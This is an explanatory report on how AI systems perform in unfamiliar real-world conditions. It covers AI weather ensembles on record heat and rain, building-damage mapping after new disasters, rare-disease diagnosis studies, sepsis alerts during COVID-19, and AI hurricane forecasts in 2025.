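A forecast can avoid the problem of averages by giving a range of possible outcomes. Weather services do this with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or calculations. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two newer AI ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on the heat records of 2022. Records were again defined for each cell and month against ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. Because weather services rarely issue raw output, they also tested a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a simple statistical correction.

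| | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records that occurred for every 100 forecast, three days ahead | 148 | 72 | About 95 | 97 |
| Improvement in the probability forecasts of records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The ranges in the top row cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. With the correction, the ECMWF ensemble missed almost as few records as the AI systems, but it predicted too many. The AI systems missed few and were well calibrated. For London on July 19, 2022, no forecast in the ECMWF ensemble reached the actual temperature, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI systems still gave such heat a substantial probability.

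The results depended heavily on the choice of reference data. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The results in the table use ECMWF's analysis, which the AI systems had learned to match. Against ERA5, their advantage mostly disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities for nighttime records.

Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's probability forecasts of records were 10 to 19% better than those of the ECMWF ensemble, and WeatherGen's were 7 to 16% better. But 50 to 52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for ECMWF's. A forecast for a whole grid cell can easily be too low for people at the hottest spot within it.

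The finding that physics-based models are better at forecasting records no longer holds for heat, at least for these systems in 2022. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models. They expected ensemble-based AI models to have similar trouble with records, but this has not held up in comparison with the physics-based ensemble. However, the newer results don't cover wind or cold, and Wessel and colleagues don't claim that AI models can extrapolate without limit.

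### Record rain

Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional errors. They do mention that GraphCast forecast the unprecedented rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which runs against their results. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, both forecast it up to eight days ahead. The rain was about twice the regional maximum in the training data, but similar storms had occurred elsewhere. The review calls this kind of transfer "translocation". FourCastNet benefited in a similar way from storms in another ocean.

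AI models did well in Hong Kong too. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) reports that before the extreme rain of early August 2025, AI models repeatedly predicted a daily total of the right order of magnitude. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted less than 100 millimeters near the city, mostly between 50 and 70.

The forecaster's dilemma applies to these cases, because researchers chose them for their extreme rain. A model that often predicted floods that never came would do equally well on them. In *MAUSAM* (2025), which evaluated AI weather models over a whole South Asian monsoon season, all the models predicted too few days with more than 50 millimeters of rain and too many with light or moderate rain. The models can therefore predict individual record storms correctly and still underestimate how often heavy rain falls.

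### Damage maps for an unfamiliar disaster

AI systems that map damage from satellite or aerial images can perform poorly on a new disaster, even if it breaks no records, because damage looks different from one event to the next. Ahn, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Generalizable Disaster Damage Assessment via Change Detection with Vision Foundation Model* that a wildfire can destroy a whole house, a hurricane may damage only the roof, and a flood can fill a house without leaving damage visible from above. Building styles, vegetation, light, camera angle and image resolution also vary.

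The share of damaged buildings also varies, even between neighboring disasters. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers two fires that burned parts of Los Angeles County at the same time in January 2025. In the areas studied, the Eaton Fire damaged 14% of the buildings and the Palisades Fire damaged 65%. It would be fairly easy to correct for a change in this share alone, but the damage can also look different from one disaster to the next.

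Most research on damage mapping uses xBD, a collection of satellite images of 850,736 buildings in 19 disasters. Human annotators graded each building as undamaged, slightly damaged, heavily damaged or destroyed. Researchers usually test a system on new images of disasters that were also in its training data. Benson and Ecker (2020), in *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, argued that this test is unrealistic and that researchers should instead test systems on disasters left out of the training data entirely.

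They trained two systems on 11 disasters and tested them on eight others. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of real damage a system finds (sensitivity) with the share of its damage markings that are correct (precision). A perfect score is 1, and a system must do well on both measures to score highly.

| | System A, familiar disasters | System A, new disasters | System B, familiar disasters | System B, new disasters |
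|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding buildings | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Grading damage | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Both systems could still find buildings in a new place, but they became much worse at judging the damage. Their damage scores on familiar disasters were almost the same, so the usual test did not show that System B would do much better on new ones. In a further test, training on more disasters narrowed the gaps but did not close them. This was early work, and researchers now more often test systems on whole disasters left out of training.

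Accuracy, the share of all pixels or buildings labeled correctly, can hide such failures. Ahn and colleagues trained a system on a Californian wildfire and floods in Nepal, then ran it on images of a tsunami in Indonesia. It was 98% accurate because almost all of the area was undamaged, but it found less than 3% of the damaged pixels. On images of a hurricane in Texas, the same system marked nearly everything as damaged. It caught 93% of the damage, but more than 95% of its markings were wrong.

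### Adapting a system to the new event

Developers can reduce these errors by training a system further on images of the new disaster, a method called domain adaptation. Mouradi and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Robust Building Damage Detection in Cross-Disaster Settings Using Domain Adaptation*, tried this with the system that won a competition on xBD. On familiar disasters, its F1 scores for the four damage grades averaged 0.80. When they applied it without adaptation to images of Louisiana after Hurricane Ida in 2021, it still found buildings well, but its average damage score fell to 0.17 and it correctly identified no destroyed buildings. After further training on labeled images of the same area, the average rose to 0.52, and a different way of sharpening the images raised it to 0.56.

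The complete failure may partly reflect how the test was set up. Mouradi and Kshirsagar report the unadapted system's results only on images that they had digitally enhanced, which may have been unlike its training images. An earlier system that they cite for comparison averaged about 0.27 without adaptation and 0.33 with it, so it failed less completely but improved less with adaptation.

The test was also very small, using about nine of the Ida collection's 87 image pairs. Destroyed buildings are rare in the collection, too. In a larger set of Ida images that *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) used, only 35 of 528 images show destroyed buildings, which make up 0.26% of the building pixels. This may be why the adapted system's score for destroyed buildings ranged from 0 to 0.52, depending on how the researchers had enhanced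 the images. Adaptation clearly helped overall, but the result doesn't show how well the system would find destroyed buildings after another hurricane.

Ahn and colleagues' system, DAVI, adapts without any human labels for the new disaster. It makes its own approximate labels in four steps:

1. A model trained on earlier disasters marks what it takes to be damage.
2. A general image model called SAM, which has no training in disasters, looks for buildings in the before and after images. If it is much less confident that a building is there afterwards, DAVI marks the spot as possible damage.
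3. DAVI combines the two sets of marks. It then removes all marks from any image in which the older model saw no damage at all, and updates others where its predictions stay stable when the image is slightly altered.
4. The system trains on the resulting map as if a person had drawn it.

This greatly improved the results on the hurricane and the tsunami. To check the output for the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, Ahn and colleagues had people label a random tenth of 1,648 image pairs. DAVI's F1 score was 0.68, compared with 0.42 for the better of two other methods that need no labels. The third step could be a weakness, because DAVI discards SAM's evidence whenever the older model misses all the damage in an image.

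Wang and colleagues' method, PANDA, needs local labels for only a few damaged buildings. It compares these with many unlabeled buildings and gradually identifies which of those are probably undamaged. They tested it on the two Los Angeles fires, using 50 labeled damaged buildings and 2,000 unlabeled ones per fire. Without adaptation, their system had found almost no damaged buildings, even though its training data included other wildfires. Its scores imply that it correctly marked an average of about nine of the 3,752 damaged buildings in the Eaton Fire area. It was still 86% accurate there, because 86% of the buildings were undamaged.

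The table shows F1 scores for these tests. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the teams defined damage differently and some scored pixels while others scored buildings.

| Disaster | No adaptation | Adapted without local labels | Adapted or trained with local labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire, California | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Hurricane, Texas | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
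| Tsunami, Indonesia | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Hurricane Ida, Louisiana | 0.17 | Not tested | 0.52 |
| Eaton Fire, Los Angeles | 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Palisades Fire, Los Angeles | 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The top three rows come from Ahn and colleagues, who trained the systems in the last column on full local labels to estimate the best score DAVI could reach. The Ida scores come from Mouradi and Kshirsagar. The scores for the Los Angeles fires come from Wang and colleagues, whose label-free results for those fires are for a method called DCPL, not DAVI.

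Adapting without labels therefore recovers much of the lost performance, but it usually does worse than using local labels and is less predictable. On the Palisades Fire, DCPL's score varied by about 17 points between runs. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, a label-free method called TPDS improved the F1 score on a volcanic eruption from 0.30 to 0.76, but reduced it on a wildfire from 0.41 to 0.24. Emergency staff would need to check and label at least a few local buildings themselves to tell reliably whether a label-free method had helped or hurt.

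### The cost of local labels

*Bayesian-Optimized Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Post-Earthquake Damage Assessment* (2026) explains that the labels needed to train a system after an earthquake are the same information that the damage assessment is supposed to produce. People therefore have to assess some of the damage by hand before the AI system can assess the rest, at the time when experts are busiest.

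The amount of labeling needed depends on the method. Mouradi and Kshirsagar used about 70 fully labeled image pairs. *Towards Label-Efficient Geospatial Foundation Model Adaptation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) used 300 labeled damaged buildings to adapt a large model already trained on many kinds of satellite images. PANDA's 50 seem to be near the low end of what works. *BRIGHT* (2025) tested seven models on disasters they had not seen. Adding a single labeled example usually improved their scores by only a few points and sometimes made them worse.

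Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards*, cite an estimate that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to assess one building from images. At that rate, 50 buildings would take one person 8 to 13 hours, or ten people about an hour. Marking a house that has burned to the ground should be much quicker. A team surveying on foot can document 20 to 100 buildings a day, so one team would have needed 80 to 400 days to cover the 7,964 buildings damaged by the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri. Labeling 50 buildings to get a usable map of thousands is worthwhile if the map can wait a few hours.

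Waiting for images often causes more delay than adapting the model. Aircraft photographed Joplin two to four days after the tornado, and the satellite images in the Los Angeles tests were taken on January 14, a week after the fires began. Clearer images or earlier flights would help some rescue teams more than a better adaptation method.

The first 50 labels might also be less useful in a real emergency than in the tests. Wang and colleagues took their labels from a finished damage assessment that experts had already corrected. Staff in a hurry would probably label the most obvious ruins first, and a system that learned only from those could miss partly damaged houses. For the Palisades Fire, where most buildings were damaged, 50 labels also left more room for improvement. Increasing the labels from 50 to 400 raised PANDA's score from 0.83 to 0.92.

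Even well-chosen labels don't remove every error. Sun, Yu and colleagues trained a system on data from Joplin and applied it to images of Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Many houses there stand next to paved terraces, which the system mistook for roofs in all 45 test images. Further training on fewer than 100 labeled images reduced the average error in damaged roof area by 87%. But in one image where people judged 52% of the visible roof area to be damaged, the system's estimate fell from 75% to 31%, so an overestimate became an underestimate of about the same size.

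### From scores to decisions

A system can score well on past events without leading to better decisions. Suppose a city opens cooling centers when the forecast reaches 38 degrees. If the forecast is 40 and the temperature hits a record 43, the error is large, but the centers open anyway. If the forecast is 37.5 and the temperature reaches 38.5, the error is small, but the centers stay closed. Zhang and colleagues' tests measured how far forecasts were from the observed values and whether they passed the old record, but the old record is seldom the threshold at which officials have to act.

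For damage maps, the F1 score treats a missed damaged building and a false alarm as equally bad. After adaptation, PANDA labeled 98% of the 26,280 buildings in the Eaton Fire area correctly, which leaves about 480 mistakes. Its two scores together imply that at least 400 of these were damaged buildings marked as undamaged, or about one damaged building in nine. This may be acceptable for estimating how much temporary housing a county needs, but it would not be if aid went only to the addresses marked as damaged. For that purpose, a system that missed fewer damaged buildings but raised more false alarms might be better, even with a lower F1 score.

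Sun, Yu and colleagues point out that the labels record what annotators could see in an image, which may not match the physical damage. A flooded house with an intact roof can count as undamaged in both the labels and the map. The system is then scored as correct, but an official who relies on the map may send nobody to check the house.

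## AI applied to patients who had no diagnosis

When a patient has no diagnosis, there is no known answer to compare an AI system's suggestion with, as there is in a benchmark. Experts and laboratories have to check the suggestion, and sometimes they can neither confirm it nor rule it out because too little is known about the gene involved. Researchers can therefore count confirmed diagnoses but can't calculate the system's accuracy, since some unconfirmed suggestions may also be right.

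### 376 unsolved cases in Boston

Kyra's diagnosis came from a study that researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. They gave 376 unsolved cases to o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the literature and reasons at length before answering. Specialists had already studied every case, and many of the cases had been through several commercial or hospital analysis programs.

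Human analysts did much of the sorting before the model received a case. Alan Beggs directs the hospital's Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, which ran the study. He explains in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that sequencing a genome produces a table of perhaps 500,000 genetic changes. Filtering out the common ones leaves up to 10,000, in 500 to 1,000 genes. The model received this shorter table, which showed each variant's rarity, likely effect on the protein, classification in the public database ClinVar, and how reliable the reading was in each family member. Most cases included data from both parents. The model also received the patient's age, sex and HPO terms, and occasionally a doctor's notes.

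Each case then went through several steps:

1. The model proposed the most plausible genetic explanation and set out the evidence for it. This took six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News.
2. At least two members of the team judged each candidate by the rules that clinical laboratories use to classify variants. They settled disagreements by consensus.
3. For promising candidates, the team arranged further tests where necessary, and a certified clinical laboratory had to confirm the variant.
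4. The patient's clinical team gave the result to the family.

A case counted as a diagnosis only if it passed every step and the experts classed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

The team ran the model twice on each solved case. Both runs found the right gene and variant in 48 of 51 cases of various conditions, and the right diagnosis in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. These scores probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the team had used the same cases to refine the model's instructions before trying unsolved ones. OpenAI reports a much lower success rate for the unsolved cases.

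| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of patients. Excluding the sudden-death cases, many of which may not have a single genetic cause, the yield would be 9.1%. The psychosis group is so small that the exact 95% confidence interval for its yield runs from about 2% to 40%.

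Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the records that the team reviewed didn't include them. The other 11 diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases, were new. The seven rediscoveries are still good evidence that the method works, because other doctors had reached the same answers independently. They also show that some patients were "unsolved" only because nobody had linked their records. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful.

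One diagnosis depended on a genetic change that was missing from the model's input. In a child with early psychosis, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems, and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. Further genome sequencing confirmed the deletion, called 22q11.2, which causes DiGeorge syndrome. A program that only ranked the variants listed in the input could not have suggested it. But the researchers didn't systematically test how well the model finds large changes of this kind, so it may miss many others.

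The study didn't measure how much work the model's false leads caused, but Beggs' account allows a rough estimate. He says the model usually returns two to six possible genetic changes per case, and that perhaps none of them is right. For 376 cases, that would be roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, or 40 to 125 per diagnosis. The reviewers may have spent little time on most of them, since they could see the model's confidence scores and focus on the most promising ones.

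Some of the unconfirmed candidates may also be right. In one old case that the center had examined several times, the model linked a patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment, to a small deletion in the gene S1PR1 by combining findings from several papers. Confirming the link will require laboratory work, and the case isn't among the 18.

The study also had no comparison group in which experts re-examined the same cases without the model. OpenAI notes that other reanalyses of heavily reviewed cases also report single-digit gains. Some of the Boston diagnoses may therefore have come simply from looking again after researchers had linked more genes to disease. Catherine Brownstein, one of the study's leaders, says that with unlimited time she or another researcher could have found the S1PR1 connection.

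Rare disease centers have limited time to review unsolved cases. About 2,000 of the 5,000 families enrolled at the Manton Center still have no diagnosis. If their cases resemble those in the study, running the model on them once might produce about 60 new diagnoses, and the center could repeat the process as knowledge grows. The study provides stronger evidence that AI makes this kind of review practical than that it can solve cases experts can't.

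### A first guess for three cents

*Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on 90 patients from an American network that takes cases other doctors could not solve. The network had diagnosed all 90 by April 2024, so the researchers could score the LLMs' answers against known diagnoses, as in a benchmark. But the LLMs worked from the summaries the network uses at the start of an evaluation, which can be incomplete and less orderly than published case reports. The median time from first symptoms to the end of the evaluation was 7.6 years.

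For each patient, the LLMs produced one list of possible genetic diseases and another of possible non-genetic ones. Two physicians scored the lists without knowing which model had written them, and a third resolved disagreements.

| | Exact diagnosis listed | Exact diagnosis, or right condition but wrong subtype | Cost and time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 23.3% | $0.03, 5 seconds |
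| Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta | 10.0% | 16.7% | Free, 120 seconds |

The historical rate for clinical review by the network's physicians was 5.6%. Only GPT-4o exceeded this rate by a statistically significant margin, and that result depends on treating 5.6% as an exact figure. The figure may come from a small sample, since five patients out of 90 would give the same percentage. If so, GPT-4o had 12 successes against the physicians' five, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

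The two rates also measure different things, because an LLM succeeded if the right disease appeared anywhere in its lists, whereas the historical rate counts diagnoses that physicians made. GPT-4o also had the advantage of hindsight. The network diagnosed some of these patients as early as 2016, and the model's training data may have included later papers about their diseases, or even about the patients themselves.

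The comparison shows that GPT-4o, a cheap general model now more than two years old, could sometimes suggest the right disease from an intake summary. This doesn't make it a better diagnostician than the network's physicians, whose full investigations eventually led to a diagnosis for all 90 patients. But at three cents for a first guess, being right about one time in eight may be enough to justify using the model, provided that checking its other suggestions isn't too expensive.

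### How much earlier?

In the test on successive hospital visits described earlier, RaDaR listed the right disease before doctors suspected it in 61% of 113 patients. Its average lead was 1.87 months, with a 95% confidence interval from about half a month to just over three months. A few patients account for much of that average. RaDaR was more than three months ahead in only 13 cases, and more than ten months ahead in five.

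On average, 46 months passed between patients' first symptoms and when doctors suspected the right disease, and 40 of those months came before the first visit to either of the two hospitals. RaDaR's lead was about 4% of that 46-month delay. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could save more time if doctors used it earlier, in ordinary clinics. This is plausible, but those clinics may have less information to give it. At the two hospitals, RaDaR was more likely to correct a wrong answer when the patient's record gained a new scan or procedure, while other kinds of new information had no clear effect. Some of its success may therefore have depended on tests that specialists chose to order.

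The main omission is how often RaDaR would have led doctors to investigate the wrong disease. RaDaR could suggest up to ten diseases per visit, and patients averaged about 4.5 visits before doctors suspected the right one, so it could have made about 45 suggestions per patient, though many were probably repeats. A full list that includes the right disease usually has nine wrong ones, and every suggestion was wrong for the 15 patients whose disease RaDaR failed to identify.

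Like most benchmarks, the study also left out patients with common illnesses. Testing these patients for a list of rare diseases might find nothing in most of them. Without knowing how often that would happen, it is impossible to judge whether diagnosing rare diseases months earlier would justify the extra tests.

### Patients whom nobody has referred

RaDaR and the Boston model can help only after a doctor has decided to investigate. ThinkRare, developed at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) in Ottawa, searches for children whose doctors haven't yet made that decision. It applies expert-written rules to about 300,000 patient records and alerts the care team when a child's history suggests a rare genetic disease. It recommends a review and possible genetic testing but doesn't name the disease.

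Eddy Craig had a heart defect, and had trouble feeding and breathing from birth. He had been to nine of CHEO's clinics before the hospital's algorithm flagged him. CHEO Research Institute's *World-first ThinkRare algorithm helps family get early diagnosis of rare genetic disorder* (2025) reports that tests then identified Char syndrome, known in only a handful of patients worldwide. The diagnosis led to a sleep assessment and yearly hearing and vision tests, and his family learned that the syndrome doesn't affect development.

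By February 2026, the hospital had referred 41 flagged children for genetic testing, and 70% of those with results had a rare disease (CHEO Research Institute, 2026). The figure is about one third for children referred in the usual way, according to the University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids*. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports that ThinkRare had led to 21 diagnoses by August.

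This suggests a false-alarm rate of about 30%, but only among children who completed testing. Testing may have missed a disease in some of them, which would make the true rate lower. But ThinkRare also flags children whom doctors then decide not to refer, and the published figures don't include how many. The team reports flagging 5 to 10 patients a month, which would be 60 to 120 children over the first year of clinical use, from March 2025. If the 41 referrals all came from that year and 70% ended in a diagnosis, about 29 children would have been diagnosed, or between a quarter and a half of those flagged. On that estimate, at least half of the alerts would not have led to a diagnosis, though many of them would have required only a brief look at the child's record.

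The rules may work differently in another hospital. In *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent applied a modified version to 175,842 patients at Boston Children's Hospital and flagged 2,678 of them. That number came from a single search through years of records, so it isn't comparable with Ottawa's monthly alerts, but it is far more patients than a genetics clinic could easily see. The team therefore trained a model to recognize patients whose histories resembled those of children who had received genetic tests. Only 152 patients both matched the rules and scored above 50% on the model. Another LLM agent then read their notes and removed 31 who had already been tested.

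A genetic counselor reviewed 15 of the patients flagged by both methods, without knowing which group they came from, and judged 12 of them (80%) worth contacting about testing. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%. A patient can also be worth testing without having a disease. Sequencing finds a cause in 25 to 50% of suspected cases, so 100 patients flagged this way might lead to 80 tests and 20 to 40 diagnoses.

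These figures look much better than the median of 3.1% for MendelScan, the search of British primary-care records, but the searches have different targets.

| Search | Patients searched | What counts as a correct flag | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRare | Children at a specialist hospital | Any rare disease, among those tested | 70% |
| RESCUE | Children at a specialist hospital | Genetic testing is appropriate and still possible | 80% (12 of 15) |
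| MendelScan | Patients of general practitioners | The one disease that the algorithm looks for | 3.1% (median) |

Rare genetic diseases are more common in a children's hospital than in general practice, and a ThinkRare flag is correct if the patient has any one of thousands of them. MendelScan's algorithms also vary widely around the median. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues estimate that 42% of flags for Williams syndrome would be correct, probably because the syndrome has a distinctive combination of features.

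All these searches can miss many patients. When Liu and colleagues required both a match with the rules and a model score of at least 20%, they found only 3.5% of the eligible patients in the hospital's own rare-disease registry. ThinkRare can't yet read doctors' notes, which contain much of the useful information. Alexandre White-Brown, who manages the project, told Spichak that data quality is worse for patients who aren't white or who live in rural areas. The system may therefore have the most trouble finding the children who already have the most trouble getting a specialist's attention.

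### The cost of a wrong suggestion

AI seems to have helped most where expert attention was scarce. ThinkRare found children whom nobody had sent to a geneticist, and the Boston model reanalyzed cases that specialists had no time to reopen. RaDaR's lead was much shorter in patients who were already seeing doctors at leading hospitals. These are different kinds of study, so they only suggest a pattern. But in both Boston and Ottawa, experts decided which suggestions to pursue, and every confirmed diagnosis depended on their work. A hospital without geneticists could run the same software but would have nobody there to check its suggestions.

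Wrong suggestions use up the same scarce time, and they can harm patients if nobody catches them. Stav Rones, a participant in the Manton Center's research, was first misdiagnosed. At the event with the Boston researchers, he said that people who don't know what they have may do things that make it worse. He also said that the right diagnosis had mattered for planning a family, a decision that a false genetic result could distort.

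None of these studies measured the harm, total cost or wasted tests from wrong suggestions. The Boston team plans to measure false positives, costs, clinicians' effort and changes in care next. Groza, Baynam and Jamuar warn in *Reimagining care of people living with rare diseases with artificial intelligence* (2026) that hospitals must set alert thresholds carefully so that flagged patients don't overwhelm their services. They recommend first running such systems in silent mode, in which the software flags patients but doctors don't see the alerts. A hospital could then compare the flags with later diagnoses and estimate the number of false alarms before the alerts led to any unnecessary tests. It would still need a trial with visible alerts to find out how doctors respond to them.

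## AI used during real emergencies

In an emergency, staff may have to rely on software that nobody has tested under the new conditions. This happened in early 2020, when COVID-19 reached American hospitals, many of which already used a sepsis alert system called the Epic Sepsis Model.

### More alerts for fewer patients

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the sepsis model's alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. Each patient could trigger at most one alert a day.

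| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share in the last column rose partly because hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14% and left the number of alerts at 953 a day. The other 410 alerts a day probably came largely from patients with COVID-19, which can cause the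 same fever, fast pulse and fast breathing as sepsis.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, nurses received more than twice as many alerts per patient as before. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital turned them off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, so it isn't clear that the additional ones were wrong. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care, so many alerts may have been for patients in real danger. But even correct alerts may have been of little use to staff, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't work against a virus.

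Most sepsis alerts are false in ordinary times too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates a model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model caught 62% of those cases and produced six false alerts for every true one. Staff who already dismiss most alerts have little attention left when the number of alerts per patient doubles.

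By tracking the share of patients with an alert, a hospital could have noticed signs of drift during the pandemic before its nurses had to complain. The share had stayed at 9 or 10% for the nine weeks up to and including the first case, then reached 15% two weeks later. Counting alerts, unlike tracking errors, doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. But the count can't show whether the alerts have become less accurate, so someone still has to look at patients' records and decide whether to turn the system off.

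### Models built during the pandemic

Researchers also built new models for COVID-19. By April 7, 2020, there were enough for Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) to publish a systematic review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*. A later review, *Conventional and Novel Diagnostic Tools for the Diagnosis of Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, reports that all the models it assessed showed good to exceptional accuracy, but all had a high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the data or methods could make the reported accuracy misleading. Researchers had released many of the models without peer review.

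Suppose researchers collect data on 100 hospital patients early in an epidemic. When they stop, 10 have died, 30 have gone home and 60 are still in the hospital. If they leave out the 60 because their outcomes are unknown, the death rate appears to be 25%. If six of the 60 later die, the real rate is 16%. The researchers could avoid the error by waiting a few more weeks, but doctors want the model now.

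Even a sound model would have gone out of date quickly. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts between March 2020 and November 2022. The death rate among patients with sepsis caused by COVID-19 fell from 33.4% to 14.9%. A model that predicted these patients' average risk correctly at the start would have predicted more than twice the true risk by the end. The death rate from bacterial sepsis held steady at about 14.5%, so the cause was specific to COVID-19, probably a mixture of vaccines, better treatment and new variants. This kind of change, in which the same diagnosis comes to carry a different risk, is called concept drift.

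### AI hurricane forecasts in 2025

Storm forecasters are much better able to check the AI systems they use in emergencies, because they later learn where each storm went and how strong it was. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for every active storm in its area every six hours and scores all its forecasts after each season. It first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the center's official scores. The AI model it covers is from Google DeepMind and produces an ensemble of forecasts, the average of which counts as the model's forecast. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of a storm's center, in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 ordinary miles). Each row compares forecasts for the same storms at the same times.

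| Ocean and lead time | DeepMind | Official human forecast | European physics-based model | American physics-based model (GFS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 26 | 31 | 38 | 46 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 67 | 81 | 103 | 129 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 173 | 169 | 175 | 362 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 28 | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 45 | 53 | 71 | 78 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 87 | 112 | 136 | 159 |

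DeepMind's model did best. It predicted storms' paths more accurately than every individual physics-based model at every lead time in both oceans, and it beat the human forecasters at most lead times. The errors in its three-day Atlantic forecasts were 18% smaller than theirs.

According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company's model gives up to an extra day of warning. The official figures support this in some cases. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the European model's two-day forecasts, which had an average error of 65 nautical miles. However, the two models' five-day forecasts there were almost equally accurate.

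The comparison with human forecasters was unusual because they could see DeepMind's forecast before issuing their own. It uses only versions of each model that were available in time. On average, the forecasters would therefore have done better in the Atlantic by copying DeepMind for forecasts up to four days ahead. But nobody knew that in advance because the model was new and had no record in live use. The table leaves out the first two Atlantic storms of the season and the first five in the eastern Pacific because the model missed them.

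The results for intensity, a storm's maximum sustained wind, were closer. The next table gives average errors in knots. The last column shows a version of HAFS, a physics-based model that American researchers built specifically for hurricanes.

| Ocean and lead time | DeepMind | Official human forecast | HAFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 9.4 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
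| Atlantic, 5 days | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 8.6 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 12.9 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 16.7 | 14.2 | 12.0 |

DeepMind roughly matched the human forecasters in the Atlantic but did worse than them in the eastern Pacific, where HAFS was best at the longest range. The European model is also physics-based, but its three-day error in the Atlantic was 29.6 knots, barely better than the 31.0 knots of a simple formula based on past storms and the current storm's recent behavior.

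### Why the strongest storms didn't defeat it

These results may seem to conflict with the tests in which AI models failed on unseen cyclones and record-breaking weather. The 2025 Atlantic season was also difficult, with three Category 5 hurricanes, more than any season on record except 2005. In three-day forecasts, the simple formula's intensity errors were 65% larger than its average for the previous five years, which suggests that the storms were unusually hard to predict. The human forecasters' errors were 45% larger than their own five-year average.

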